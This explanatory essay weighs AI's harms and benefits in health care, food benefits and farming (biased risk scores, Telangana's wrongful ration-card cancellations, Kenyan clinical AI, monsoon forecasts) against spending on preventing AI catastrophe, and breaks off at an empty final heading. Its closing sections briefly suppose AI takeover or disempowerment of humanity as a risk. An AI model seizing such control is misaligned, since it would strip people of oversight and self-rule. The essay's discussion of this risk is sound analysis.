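Some American hospitals run programmes that give their sickest patients extra nursing support and appointments, and use a risk score to choose who gets a place. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines a widely used score at one large hospital. The software used a patient's insurance claims to predict the cost of their care over the next year. The hospital automatically put forward everyone in the top 3% for the programme, and asked doctors to consider patients with somewhat lower scores.

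Cost is a poor stand-in for illness when some people find it harder to get care. Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, so the score rated them healthier than they were. At the cut-off for automatic selection, Black patients had 4.8 chronic illnesses on average and white patients had 3.8. A Black patient with four illnesses could miss out on a nurse's help while a healthier white patient got it. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that selecting Black and white patients at the same level of illness would have raised the Black share of those automatically selected from 17.7% to 46.5%.

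The score predicted cost accurately, so testing its accuracy would not have revealed the problem. The repair was fairly simple. The researchers worked with the software's developer on a version that predicted a mixture of health and cost, which cut the measured bias by 84%. In 2024 the US health department issued a rule requiring hospitals and insurers that take federal money to make reasonable efforts to find and reduce discrimination from such tools.

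By industry estimates, hospitals and insurers applied risk scores of this kind to about 200 million Americans a year. Most of those people were never candidates for extra help, so the number who lost a place is much smaller. Those who did could still see their usual doctors, which makes the harm less severe than losing treatment altogether.

### An AI assistant in Nairobi

In poor countries the more common problem is that nobody has installed a tool that would help. Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, has installed one. Most of its patients see a clinical officer, who has three years of training and a one-year internship rather than a medical degree. During the visit, a program called AI Consult sends the officer's notes to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that newer ones have since surpassed. It then shows a green mark if there is no concern, a yellow one with advice, or a red one with a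 warning. The officer must acknowledge a red warning before continuing, but still makes every decision.

Michigan Public (2026) describes how this worked for one infant. Njeri, a clinical officer, credits the tool's checks on her work for an examination in which she heard a whoosh through her stethoscope, a possible sign of a heart defect. A specialist confirmed the defect and started the child on medication. Otherwise, Njeri said, "that child would have just gone home."

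At a clinic with paper records, the same child probably would have gone home. AI Consult needs typed notes and a working connection, and Penda had used electronic records since 2017. Its staff also had to write Kenyan treatment guidelines into the model's instructions and adjust the warnings so that officers would not start ignoring them. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) argues that fitting AI into clinics now holds back progress more than the quality of the models does. Software also cannot supply the specialist and medicine the child needed, or the surgery the child may need.

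### What the Kenyan studies measured

Korom and colleagues, who work for Penda, OpenAI and the Nairobi county government, compared clinicians with and without AI Consult across 39,849 visits at 15 clinics. Independent physicians checked the notes from some of the visits for mistakes. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. The published figures imply that diagnostic errors fell from about 35% of visits to 29%, and treatment errors from about 55% to 48%. Across all of Penda's clinics, that would prevent diagnostic errors in about 22,000 visits a year.

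However, the physicians judged only the notes, so a tool that prompts clinicians to write fuller notes could raise the ratings more than it improves the care. When staff telephoned patients afterwards, 3.8% of those in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that was not statistically significant.

A randomised trial published in June 2026, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, was a stronger test. The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without the tool, and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The main outcome, treatment failure within 14 days as judged by experts, occurred in 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other, again not a significant difference, and deaths and hospital admissions were similar, according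 to the medical reference service epocrates. Blinded reviewers still rated the diagnoses and treatment plans as better with AI. They judged more than 90% of 1,000 high-severity warnings to be safe and appropriate, and the researchers linked no serious adverse event to the tool. ReachMD adds that antibiotic-related spending was lower with AI.

The trial does not rule out a worthwhile benefit or a modest harm. With about 4,850 patients in each group, a rough 95% confidence interval for the effect runs from 0.4 percentage points fewer failures to 0.8 points more. The true interval is wider because patients of the same clinician tend to have similar results. Few patients in either group had a treatment failure, so the tool had few failures to prevent. The 14-day count would also miss a heart defect that caused trouble years later.

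Some of the gains may be possible without AI. In 2019 and 2020 Penda installed a simpler system that reminded clinicians of the guidelines for common conditions. Together with other efforts to improve quality, it raised adherence to them from 40% to over 90% within a year. The system covered too few conditions to catch many other mistakes, but a charity choosing what to fund in a poor clinic should compare AI with cheap reminders as well as with doing nothing.

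### Is the net effect good or bad?

No one has reliably estimated AI's net effect on access to care. The American data are counts of refused requests, the Kenyan studies mostly count clinical errors, and neither shows how many people became sicker or healthier because of AI.

The balance between these harms and benefits depends heavily on missing numbers, so every share in this rough calculation is a guess. Suppose AI caused 5% of the 4.1 million refusals in 2024, all of those were wrong, and one in ten led to serious harm. AI would then have seriously harmed 20,500 people. Suppose also that assistants like AI Consult spread to 100 times as many visits as Penda handles, and prevented 2.2 million diagnostic errors a year. If 1% of those errors would have caused serious harm, the assistants would spare 22,000 people and the two effects would nearly cancel. If the share is 0.1%, they would spare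 2,200, far fewer than the refusals harmed.

Even an accurate total would not show who gains and who loses. A correct diagnosis for a child in Nairobi does not help a retired man in Wisconsin whose insurer has stopped paying. The larger opportunity is probably in poor countries, where most of the 4.6 billion people without full health coverage live. But the trial gives little reason to assume that a chatbot in every clinic would give many of them adequate care.

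### What human review and appeals can fix

UnitedHealthcare says that only a human reviewer can issue a final refusal. That protects patients only if the reviewer is free to disagree with the software. Potter reports that naviHealth's target for 2023 was to keep rehabilitation stays within 1% of the number of days the algorithm projected, and that staff who missed it risked discipline. On a 17-day stay, 1% is about four hours. Obermeyer and colleagues found that even without such a target, doctors who could overrule the risk score corrected only a small part of its bias, far less than a better score would have.

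People can also ignore correct advice from software. Penda's first version of AI Consult gave advice only when clinicians asked for it, which they did in about 60% of visits, and they often did not act on correct suggestions. The later version checked every visit and made clinicians read the most serious warnings.

Appeals usually succeed, but few people make them. In the skilled nursing example, appeals overturned about 21 refusals for every 1,000 requests. If the unchallenged refusals were wrong as often as the appealed ones, appeals corrected only 18% of the mistakes. Across all Medicare Advantage care in 2024, patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of refusals, and insurers fully or partly reversed 80.7% of those they reconsidered. Even a successful appeal may take too long for someone who has just left hospital.

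A decision that nobody can explain is even harder to appeal. In 2016 Arkansas began using an algorithm instead of nurses to decide how many hours of home care disabled people received. *What happens when an algorithm cuts your health care* (Lecher, 2018) describes how Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy, had her care cut from 56 hours a week to 32. The nurse who assessed her could not tell her why. The software's errors emerged only after Legal Aid lawyers sued. It handled diabetes wrongly, and a coding error affecting cerebral palsy had given hundreds of people the wrong hours, usually too few. In 2018 a state judge ordered Arkansas to stop using the algorithm because the state had not given the public proper notice before adopting it.

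Regulators could find such errors by reviewing a random sample of the refusals that nobody appealed. They would then learn whether the true number of wrongful skilled nursing refusals is closer to 21 or 114 per 1,000. The inspector general has asked the agency that runs Medicare to collect data on individual requests, including the type of service and the contractor involved. The agency is piloting more detailed reporting this year and expects to extend it to all plans in 2027.

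## Food and income support: wrongful exclusion and better forecasts

Governments use software to decide who gets subsidised food or cash benefits. Most people in these programmes are already poor, so wrongly losing a benefit can leave them without enough to eat within weeks. AI can also help people get food, most directly through weather forecasts that small farmers use to decide when to plant.

### How software removes someone from a benefit

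Suppose a food programme excludes any family that owns a car. The government needs to find the names that appear in both its list of families in the programme and its vehicle register. Clerks may have spelled the same name "Murali" in one database and "Muralee" in the other, so a search for exact matches would miss many car owners.

Entity resolution links such records. As Amnesty International (2024) explains, the software first discards pairs of records that clearly belong to different people. It then scores how likely each remaining pair is to describe the same person, often using machine learning, and groups the matches into one profile. If the profile includes a car, the system flags the family as ineligible, and an official or the software stops the benefit. Other systems score each household's risk of fraud instead of applying fixed rules.

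Someone has to choose the score at which two records count as a match. A lower cut-off identifies more car owners, but it also wrongly lists more people as owning cars. Amnesty International argues that a government that bought the system to save money has an incentive to accept more of these false matches.

Even a low rate of false matches can make many of the flags wrong. Suppose 300 of 10,000 families own a car. The software correctly flags 270 of them, but it also wrongly matches a car to 1% of the other 9,700 families, or 97. About 26% of the flagged families then have no car. If the software wrongly matches 5% instead of 1%, the share rises to 64%.

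These errors do little damage if an official visits each flagged family before cancelling its benefits, but much more if the government cancels first and makes the family prove that it does not own a car, especially if nobody tells the family which car the software found.

### Cancelled ration cards in Telangana

The Indian state of Telangana uses an entity resolution system called Samagra Vedika, built by Posidex Technologies. It began in 2016 as a police tool for profiling people of interest, and the state started testing it in the food programme the same year. It combines information from as many as 30 government databases. Officials must check its result before deciding on an application and must give reasons and evidence to overrule it, according to the Pulitzer Center's *How an Algorithm Denied Food to Thousands of Poor in India's Telangana* (2024).

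Bismillah Bee, a 67-year-old widow in Hyderabad, peels garlic for a living and shares three rooms with 12 relatives. Her ration card had entitled her and her husband to up to 12 kilograms of rice at one rupee per kilogram, when the market price was about 40 rupees. The state cancelled the card in 2016 and rejected her renewal application in 2021 because Samagra Vedika had matched her husband, a rickshaw puller called Syed Ali, to a car owner called Syed Hyder Ali.

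Bee traced the car to its real owner with help from a local charity. Officials accepted that the match was wrong but then told her that her family earned too much, which was also untrue. In January 2024, more than seven years after losing the card, she was still waiting for a new one.

Telangana cancelled more than 1.86 million ration cards between 2014 and 2019, and rejected 142,086 new applications without notice. The social activist S. Q. Masood challenged the cancellations in court, complaining that cardholders had never had a hearing. In April 2022, two judges of the Supreme Court of India ordered the state to check, by visiting the families, all the cards it had cancelled under central government directives from 2016 (*S Q Masood versus State of Telangana & Ors*, 2022). The court told the state that the case was "not a luxury litigation," as Chowdhury (2022) reports in *'You Cannot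 Cancel Before Verification'*.

The state received 491,899 applications for a new check. By July 2022 it had processed 205,734 of them and approved 15,471, or 7.5% of those processed. The Pulitzer Center concludes that the state had wrongly rejected at least 7.5% of the cards, but that rate applies only to families whose requested checks were completed. The table shows how the total changes if the rate also applies to other families. It assumes 3.2 people per card, the average implied by the state's July 2026 totals in Deccan Chronicle's *Ration Card e-KYC Mandatory by July 31; No Deadline Extension Yet*.

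| Assumption | Wrongly cancelled cards | People affected |
|---|---:|---:|
| Only the cards restored by July 2022 | 15,471 | 50,000 |
| 7.5% of everyone who asked for a check | 37,000 | 120,000 |
| 7.5% of all 1.9 million cancelled cards | 143,000 | 460,000 |

The figure in the last row could be too high, because families with strong claims were probably more likely to apply, and some may have become eligible only after the state cancelled their cards. It could also be too low, because the officials who reviewed the cancellations worked for the government that had made them. In Bee's case, they refused for a second wrong reason.

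Telangana has said that it links a car or house to the wrong person in less than 5% of cases, and that it has corrected most of these errors. Outsiders cannot check these claims. The state refused to release the source code, saying that the company had rights over it. Amnesty International spent a year planning to test Posidex's general matching software with invented records, but the price of access was too high.

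### Simple rules can do the same damage

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, calculated debts by simple averaging, without machine learning. It took a person's annual income from tax records, divided it evenly across the year's 26 fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported while on benefits. Someone who earned A$26,000 from July to December, then lost the job and correctly claimed benefits, would appear to have earned A$1,000 in every fortnight of unemployment. The government demanded repayment unless the person could show otherwise, often with payslips that were several years old. A Federal Court judge who approved a settlement in 2021 put the unlawful claims at about A$1.76 billion, against roughly 433,000 people.

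From 2013 the Dutch tax authority used a machine-learning model to score applications for childcare benefit by their risk of error or fraud, and staff examined those with the highest scores. Not having Dutch nationality could raise an applicant's score. But the model only helped choose whom to investigate. Officials then treated small paperwork mistakes as grounds for reclaiming the whole benefit, sometimes tens of thousands of euros. They also pursued families selected by other means. The affair harmed tens of thousands of parents, and the government resigned over it in January 2021.

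### How far is AI to blame?

AI is responsible for some of the wrongful cancellations in Telangana. A search for exact matches would not have linked Syed Ali to Syed Hyder Ali, and an official who visited the house would probably have noticed there was no car. Software also lets a state screen millions of families without visiting any of them.

However, some of the 1.86 million cancellations came before the state had the software, and others had different technical causes. The Caravan's *Cancelled ration cards deprived Telangana's poor of food rations amid lockdown* describes a family of six whose fingerprints all failed at the ration shop, and the dealer then told them their card no longer existed. Officials, not the software, chose to cancel cards without a hearing and to make families prove their innocence. Robodebt imposed the same burden of proof, though its calculations required only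 division.

Telangana's experience after its government changed in late 2023 also suggests that policy matters more than software. South First's *Telangana employs same tech to issue new ration cards* (2024) reports that the state was using the same technology to process new applications in January 2024, but the new government wanted to issue cards. Murthy's *Telangana* (2025) reports that by July 2025 officials had approved 369,095 applications that year and rejected only 16,391, although most of the 2.8 million applicants were still waiting. The number of cards rose from 9.0 million at the change of government (Hyderabad News Hunt, *Telangana crosses one crore white ration cards*, 2025) to 10.5 million in July 2026.

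Jayesh Ranjan, the senior official in the state's information technology department, defends Samagra Vedika by saying that the old system of visits was opaque and led to corruption. If officials used to take bribes or favour their friends, the software may have protected some poor families as well as harming others. A fair comparison would need the rate of wrongful exclusion before 2016, which the state has not provided.

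Most of the harm in these three cases therefore seems to come from administrative policy, with AI adding a new source of error and making it easy to apply a harsh policy to everyone. This weakens the claim that these deprivations belong in an AI budget. A campaign for hearings and home visits would have helped the victims of all three programmes, while a more accurate algorithm would not have helped the victims of Robodebt.

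India may soon repeat the experiment on a larger scale. In November 2026 the central government was preparing to remove ineligible cardholders across the country, according to the Telugu-language news outlet Andhrajyothy (2026). A study by the national food department had found people with cars, air conditioners and government jobs receiving free rations. About two thirds of India's 1.4 billion people are entitled to grain under the national programme. If the government removed 10 million cards and 7.5% of the removals were wrong, 750,000 households would lose food they were due.

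### What it costs to correct a mistake

Telangana spends about 130 billion rupees a year on free rice for 9.56 million households, according to Particle.news' *Telangana Launches 5.61 Lakh New Ration Cards in Single-Phase Drive*. That is about 13,600 rupees, or roughly $160, per household. Restoring a wrongly cancelled card therefore costs the state about that much a year, which it already owed.

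The extra cost comes from finding the mistakes. If a home visit costs 500 rupees (about $6) and 7.5% of cancellations are wrong, officials would need about 13 visits to find one wrongly excluded household, at a cost of 6,650 rupees. That is about half of what the state spends on the household's rice in a year. Visiting all 1.9 million households would cost 950 million rupees, less than 4% of the cost of supplying them with rice for a year at today's rates. A government could therefore visit every household before cancelling its card and still keep nearly all the savings from removing people who do not qualify.

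A new card issued late does not replace the benefits a household has already missed. At the prices in Bee's case, 12 kilograms of subsidised rice saved her household 468 rupees a month. Over seven years, that comes to about 39,000 rupees, or $470.

### Forecasting the monsoon

Much of Indian agriculture depends on a single rainy season of about four months, and farmers have to guess when it will start. Sometimes a dry spell follows the first rains, and farmers who have already planted may lose the crop. Those who wait too long have a shorter growing season.

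In 2025 India's agriculture ministry sent weekly forecasts of the local start of the monsoon to 38 million farmers in 13 states. Aitken, Masiwal and colleagues (2026) describe the method in *Designing probabilistic AI monsoon forecasts to inform agricultural decision-making*. They combined two AI weather models, one from Google and one from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, with a statistical model based on 124 years of Indian rainfall records. The statistical model takes account of whether the rains have already come, which every farmer knows. In one region, past dates alone give a 9% chance that the monsoon will start in the week after 26 June. If it has not started by 26 June, the chance is 42%.

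On their own, the AI models did not reliably beat the statistical model for forecasts more than a week ahead, so sending out their raw output could have left some farmers worse informed than before. The combined system beat both historical averages and the statistical model. At one week ahead, it improved on the statistical model by about 15% on the Brier score, a standard measure of how far forecast probabilities are from what happens.

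The 2025 monsoon was a good test of the combined system. It reached mainland India on 24 May, eight days early, but had stopped moving north by 29 May and stayed stalled for more than two weeks. The system predicted the pause. Farmers received no other forecast of it, according to the Innovation Commission's *Harnessing Artificial Intelligence to Empower Farmers with Weather Information* (2025).

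### What farmers gain from a forecast

A summary from PIB, the Indian government's press office, reports that 31 to 52% of the farmers surveyed changed when they sowed or prepared their land because of the 2025 forecasts. Aitken and colleagues argue that changed decisions are a better test of a forecast than harvests or profits. A cautious farmer might respond to a drought warning by buying drought-resistant seed that yields less in a normal year. If the drought does not come, the harvest is smaller, but the farmer was still right to buy the seed. This is a good argument that farmers value forecasts, but it does not show how many families the forecasts keep from going hungry.

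The most detailed trial, also in Telangana, covered 250 villages. Burlig, Jina and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Range Forecasts as Climate Adaptation*, randomly assigned each village to receive a monsoon forecast at least a month ahead, insurance, or neither. The forecast came from Germany's Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, so the trial is evidence about what farmers do with an accurate forecast, not about the 2025 AI system.

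The forecast predicted an average monsoon, which was bad news for the third of farmers who had expected an early one. They planted 22% less land than similar farmers without a forecast, and their farm profits fell. But they were also 36% more likely to run another business, and they cut their debts in half and ended the season with over $560 more in net savings. The third who had been too pessimistic planted 15% more land and produced 22% more, but on average their profits barely changed.

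In an earlier summary of the trial, Burlig, Jina and colleagues (2024) estimated an overall gain of 0.06 standard deviations on a welfare index. That would move a farmer from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd. The poorest farmers had the largest increase in profits, but neither summary reports an effect on hunger. The trial also followed only farmers and not the labourers they hire, who may lose work when a farmer plants less land.

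Text-message forecasts had a bigger effect in a larger trial in Kenya, raising yields by 12% among nearly 10,000 farmers, according to *Tomorrow.io, TomorrowNow.org, and One Acre Fund Boost Kenyan Farmers' Yields by 12%* (2025). That is a press release from the company that supplied the forecasts, and the Telangana trial showed that higher yields do not always bring higher profits.

The 2026 monsoon was a different test for forecasts because it came with El Niño, a warming of the Pacific that often weakens Indian rains. *Monsoon 2026 has arrived, but India's rain season begins under El Niño* (Sangomla, 2026) reports that the India Meteorological Department predicted the monsoon would reach Kerala, in the far south, five days early, but it came late. The Kerala forecast is separate from the local ones, and the monsoon's arrival date there is a poor guide to when rain will reach the rest of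 India. But *When the rains miss 'Ashar'* (Saha, Prasanna and Ravikanth, 2026) describes small farmers with a shrinking window for sowing, erratic June rains and weak local advice.

By August 2026 the department's AI-based weather advice had reached 52.8 million farmers. The agriculture ministry told parliament that it had not specifically assessed AI's effect on farming, according to IndiAgri's *AI reaches over 5.28 crore farmers, but Centre yet to assess impact* (2026).

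Forecasts cost so little that even a small effect could justify them. The Innovation Commission reports that sending the 2025 messages cost less than half a cent per farmer and cites benefits of up to $141 per farmer. The half-cent figure excludes the cost of building and testing the system, and $141 is the top of the range. The OpenAI Foundation's *AI forecasting for smallholder farmers* gives a more realistic cost of 60 cents per farmer, based on a plan to spend $60 million on reaching 100 million farmers over three years. At that rate, reaching about 270 farmers costs as much as one Telangana household's free rice for a year. If forecasts save more than one in 270 of those farmers' families from a year without enough food, they prevent hunger at a lower cost than the rice does.

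## The expected-value case for preventing catastrophe first

Money spent on preventing an AI catastrophe could instead pay for cheap direct help such as subsidised rice and monsoon forecasts. The argument for putting prevention first is that a global catastrophe would be so bad that making it even slightly less likely is worth more than a great deal of direct help. Some versions count everyone who might ever live, and others count only people alive now.

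### The argument from the size of the future

*Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) estimates how many people could live on the energy that stars now radiate into empty space. The Virgo Supercluster, a group of galaxies that includes our own, has about $10^{13}$ stars. If each star could support ten billion people, more than ten trillion potential lives would be lost for every second that settling the supercluster is delayed. If people could live as computer simulations, the loss would be about $10^{29}$ potential lives a second.

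Bostrom concluded that safety matters far more than speed, even though these numbers seem to favour the fastest possible technological progress. Our choices might delay settlement by decades, a tiny fraction of the billions of years that galaxies last. If the stars stay usable for a billion years, a delay of 10 million years wastes only 1% of their potential. Someone who wants as many good lives as possible should therefore accept a delay that long to cut existential risk by one percentage point.

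*The Case for Strong Longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill, 2021) applies this kind of reasoning to how a society or donor should spend money today. It defines the far future as everything after about the next 100 years. Steps 1 to 6 below summarise the paper's argument, and steps 7 and 8 extend it to preventing catastrophe first.

1. A person's welfare matters equally whenever they live, and the value of an uncertain option is its expected value.
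2. The expected number of future people is enormous.
3. Some states of the world would last for an extremely long time once reached. Extinction is one, and rule by a superintelligent AI could be another.
4. Spending money now can make a good lasting state more likely and a bad one less likely.
5. The expected benefit to people in the far future is many times greater than the most good the same money could do in the near future.
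6. In the most important decisions, the best options are therefore those that are best, or nearly best, for the far future.
7. Preventing existential catastrophe is the best way to improve the far future.
8. Preventing existential catastrophe should therefore come first.

*Beyond Existential Risk* disputes step 7. Even for those who accept all the other steps, the conclusion depends heavily on the numbers behind steps 2 and 5.

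Greaves and MacAskill use three figures for the expected number of future people. The lowest, $10^{14}$, or 100 trillion, assumes ten billion lives a century for a million years, which is within the normal lifespan of a mammal species. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of their paper reaches the same figure by assuming a 0.1% chance that humanity survives for the billion years that Earth stays habitable. The middle figure, $10^{18}$, requires only a one-in-a-billion chance that people settle the solar system. Their main estimate is $10^{24}$, which they still consider cautious. A civilisation spread across the Milky Way could contain $10^{36}$ biological lives, so a 0.01% chance of one would add $10^{32}$ to the expected total.

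Their benchmark for near-term spending is insecticide-treated bednets, which at the time saved a life from malaria for about $4,000. For AI, they assume at least a 0.1% chance this century of a catastrophe as bad as extinction, and estimate that $1 billion of careful spending would prevent at least 1% of such catastrophes. That spending would therefore lower the risk by at least 0.001 percentage points. The table compares the expected number of lives saved per $100.

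| Use of $100 | $10^{24}$ future people | $10^{18}$ | $10^{14}$ |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Finding the remaining large asteroids | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |
| Strengthening health systems against pandemics | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |
| AI safety | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 |
| Bednets (near-term benefit only) | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |

On the main estimate of the number of future people, all three ways of preventing catastrophe beat bednets by an enormous margin. On the lowest estimate, only AI safety does. For anyone who doubts that people will ever settle space, the case therefore depends on the AI figures, and Greaves and MacAskill acknowledge that no hard quantitative evidence supports them. Bednets would do more good than AI safety if there were $10^{14}$ future people, the risk of an AI catastrophe were 0.001%, and $1 billion removed only 0.001% of that risk. Greaves and MacAskill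 consider that combination unreasonable, but other people might not.

### Which moral views support it

The first step rules out treating welfare as less important just because it comes later. Even a small discount makes a large difference. With 100 million births a year and a discount of 1% a year, an endless future counts for no more than ten billion lives today. On Greaves and MacAskill's assumptions about AI, $100 of safety work would then save 0.01 lives, fewer than the same money spent on bednets. But the same discount would make a death a century from now count only 37% as much as a death today, and most moral philosophers reject such discounting.

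Some people also deny that it is a loss when someone never comes to exist. They think extinction is bad mainly because it harms the people who die. Greaves and MacAskill reply that an AI takeover might leave a vast population under bad rule, possibly including conscious AIs. Preventing that would improve lives that will exist anyway, so it matters even on many views that give no weight to people who never exist.

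Even if an argument correctly identifies the best outcome, morality may not always require people to bring it about, as another Global Priorities Institute *Summary* points out. A donor could agree that AI safety does the most good in expectation and still think it permissible to feed a hungry neighbour first.

Longtermists also have reason to care about disasters that leave survivors. Beckstead (2015), in *The Long-Term Significance of Reducing Global Catastrophic Risks*, argues that events killing hundreds of millions are much more likely than extinction for almost every risk, with the possible exception of AI. Civilisation would probably recover, but historians disagree about what caused the progress of the past few centuries, so nobody can be sure that progress would resume. Leaving AI aside, Beckstead guesses that these smaller disasters threaten the long-term future about as much as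 extinction does.

### Counting only people alive now

Bostrom also considered people who care only about those already alive. For them, sudden extinction would cost each person about 40 years of life on average. He judged this loss to be in the same ballpark as poverty, hunger and disease, and concluded that priorities would then depend on detailed calculations. The simplest such calculation is

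$$\text{cost per life saved} = \frac{\text{spending}}{\text{population} \times \text{baseline risk} \times \text{relative reduction}}$$

The baseline risk is the chance that a catastrophe kills everyone if nobody spends the money. The relative reduction is the share of that risk the money removes.

A rough calculation from 2022 assumed that $100 million a year for 30 years, or $3 billion in total, would remove 1% of the risk from AI. It took its 10% baseline risk from the philosopher Toby Ord. With 8 billion people, the result is

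$$\frac{\$3\text{ billion}}{8\text{ billion} \times 0.10 \times 0.01} = \$375$$

At the time, GiveWell, which researches charities, estimated that the best global health programmes saved a life for about $4,500. Preventing an AI catastrophe therefore appeared to cost a twelfth as much per life saved, even without counting future people.

However, the 1% was little more than a guess. To match global health's $4,500 per life saved, the $3 billion has to prevent about 667,000 deaths in expectation. The baseline risk implies 800 million expected deaths, so the money has to remove 667,000 divided by 800 million, or about 0.083%, of the risk to break even. If it removes less, spending it on global health would save more lives in expectation.

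Greaves and MacAskill's more cautious assumptions reverse the order, making bednets the cheaper way to save people alive today. Lowering the risk by 0.001 percentage points saves 80,000 of 8 billion living people in expectation. At a cost of $1 billion, that is $12,500 a life, about three times the cost of saving one with bednets. Unlike the 2022 calculation, their case for AI safety over bednets therefore depends on counting future people.

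### The comparison with current figures

GiveWell's figures have changed little. GiveWell (2021, last updated November 2025) estimates that saving a life costs an average of $3,500 with vitamin A supplements, $4,000 with malaria medicine, $4,500 with vaccination incentives and $5,500 with bednets. According to its *Metrics Report 2025* (2026), GiveWell directed $427 million to charities in a year and expects this to save about 86,000 lives. That is about $5,000 a life if all the money went to life-saving programmes, and less if some went elsewhere.

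Saving the next life will probably cost more than the average. GiveWell's *Scaling Our Impact, With Support From a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026) reports that it now funds programmes it estimates to be 6 times as cost-effective as its benchmark, which is based on giving cash to people in extreme poverty. It used to require 8 times. Coefficient Giving, the foundation behind that commitment, says in *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell's Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) that it will now pay up to $100 for a year of healthy life. If saving a young child adds 60 healthy years, that is up to $6,000 a life.

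The world's population is now about 8.3 billion, which lowers the $375 figure to about $360. To match GiveWell's averages, the $3 billion would have to remove between 0.066% and 0.10% of the risk, depending on the health programme. GiveWell calls its numbers extremely rough and warns readers not to take them literally, but they are based on trials and on counts of nets and pills, unlike the figure for AI safety.

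Growth in AI safety spending could change the comparison more. Around 2020 the largest funder, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), spent less than $30 million a year on risks from advanced AI. It announced in July that it is rapidly expanding its AI work but gave no total. Each extra dollar probably achieves less as spending grows, and a common assumption is that every doubling of the total removes the same amount of risk. On that assumption, if $360 a life was right at the old level of spending, a tenfold increase would raise the cost of saving one more life to about $3,600, close to the cost of saving a life with vitamin A.

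Counting lives rather than years of life also slightly overstates the advantage of preventing catastrophe, because most of the people whom malaria programmes save are young children. If a child gains 60 years and the average person would lose 40 in a catastrophe, AI safety work at $360 per life saved costs $9 per year of life, compared with $75 for a health programme at $4,500 per life saved. This reduces the advantage of AI safety from a factor of about twelve to about eight. The advantage shrinks further if some AI catastrophes would disempower people without killing them, because preventing those would not save 8.3 billion lives.

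Someone who cares only about living people can have reason to favour faster technology. Bostrom points out that advanced technology might cure ageing in time for some people now alive, who could then live extremely long lives. An AI slowdown might protect those people from catastrophe, but some of them would die of old age while waiting. Someone who cares only about the living has to weigh those deaths against the added safety, whereas a longtermist can accept a delay of decades for a small gain in safety.

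### How likely is an AI catastrophe?

Estimates of the risk of an AI catastrophe vary much more than estimates of the cost of preventing malaria. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers in which the median respondent gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. An earlier survey of 352 researchers, which Greaves and MacAskill cite, also had a median of 5%.

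*Forecasting Existential Risks* (Karger and colleagues, 2023) reports a 2022 tournament in which specialists debated the risks with superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting world events. The median specialist gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. The table applies each estimate to 8.3 billion people and $3 billion of spending.

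| Source of estimate | Baseline risk | Cost per life if the money removes 1% of the risk | Reduction needed to match $4,500 a life |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Toby Ord | 10% | $360 | 0.08% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | 5% | $720 | 0.16% |
| Specialists, 2022 | 3% | $1,200 | 0.27% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | 0.38% | $9,500 | 2.1% |

These estimates do not all describe the same event. Ord's covers any existential catastrophe from AI in the next century, the researchers' includes disempowerment and sets no deadline, and the tournament's covers only extinction. All of them predate the large advances of 2025 and 2026, so the same people may believe something different now. They still show that a donor who trusts the superforecasters needs to be much more optimistic about safety research than one who trusts Ord.

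### How soon could it happen?

In November, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, predicted that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow down (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*). The group means a system so good that an AI company would rather rely on it alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. The group also gives a 35 to 65% chance that AI will outperform top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

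Lifland and colleagues rely mainly on METR's estimate that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, guessed that AI's contribution to the research accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues therefore calculate that AI has made progress 1.7 times faster. Less than three months earlier, they had put the chance of that much acceleration by November at under 4%, even in their most aggressive model.

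Such a large surprise is a reason both to take the new evidence seriously and to doubt the model. The group's dates have moved several times this year. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved one member's median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their forecasts had hardly changed. The group has also predicted faster progress than occurred. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the pace they had predicted, a figure they later raised to about 75%.

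A forecast of when powerful AI will arrive does not by itself show whether it will kill anyone. Someone could accept the dates that Lifland and colleagues give and still put the chance of catastrophe at 1%. Lifland and colleagues themselves believe that companies are not on track to make a superhuman AI researcher safe, and they call for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement.

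The sooner an AI catastrophe happened, the more years of life people alive today would lose. If AI caused extinction in 2028, almost everyone who died would be a person now living, with about 40 years left on average. If it happened in 2066, and half of today's population had already died and the rest had 20 years left, people now alive would lose an average of ten years each, a quarter as much. Short timelines therefore make AI catastrophe a serious concern even for people with no interest in the far future.

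Shorter timelines also leave less time to prevent a catastrophe. The 2022 calculation spread its $3 billion over 30 years. At that rate, donors starting now would have spent only about $100 million by the end of 2027. They could try to spend faster, but good researchers take years to train, and a rushed project might reduce risk less per dollar. The shorter the timeline, the more the case depends on work that can have an effect almost immediately, such as testing models before release.

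Short AI timelines can also make global health more urgent. Coefficient Giving expects that powerful AI, if handled safely, could make everyone much richer and reduce the need for aid. It gives this as a secondary reason to spend its global health money sooner, since children who die of malaria before that happens would not benefit.

### What ordinary government accounting supports

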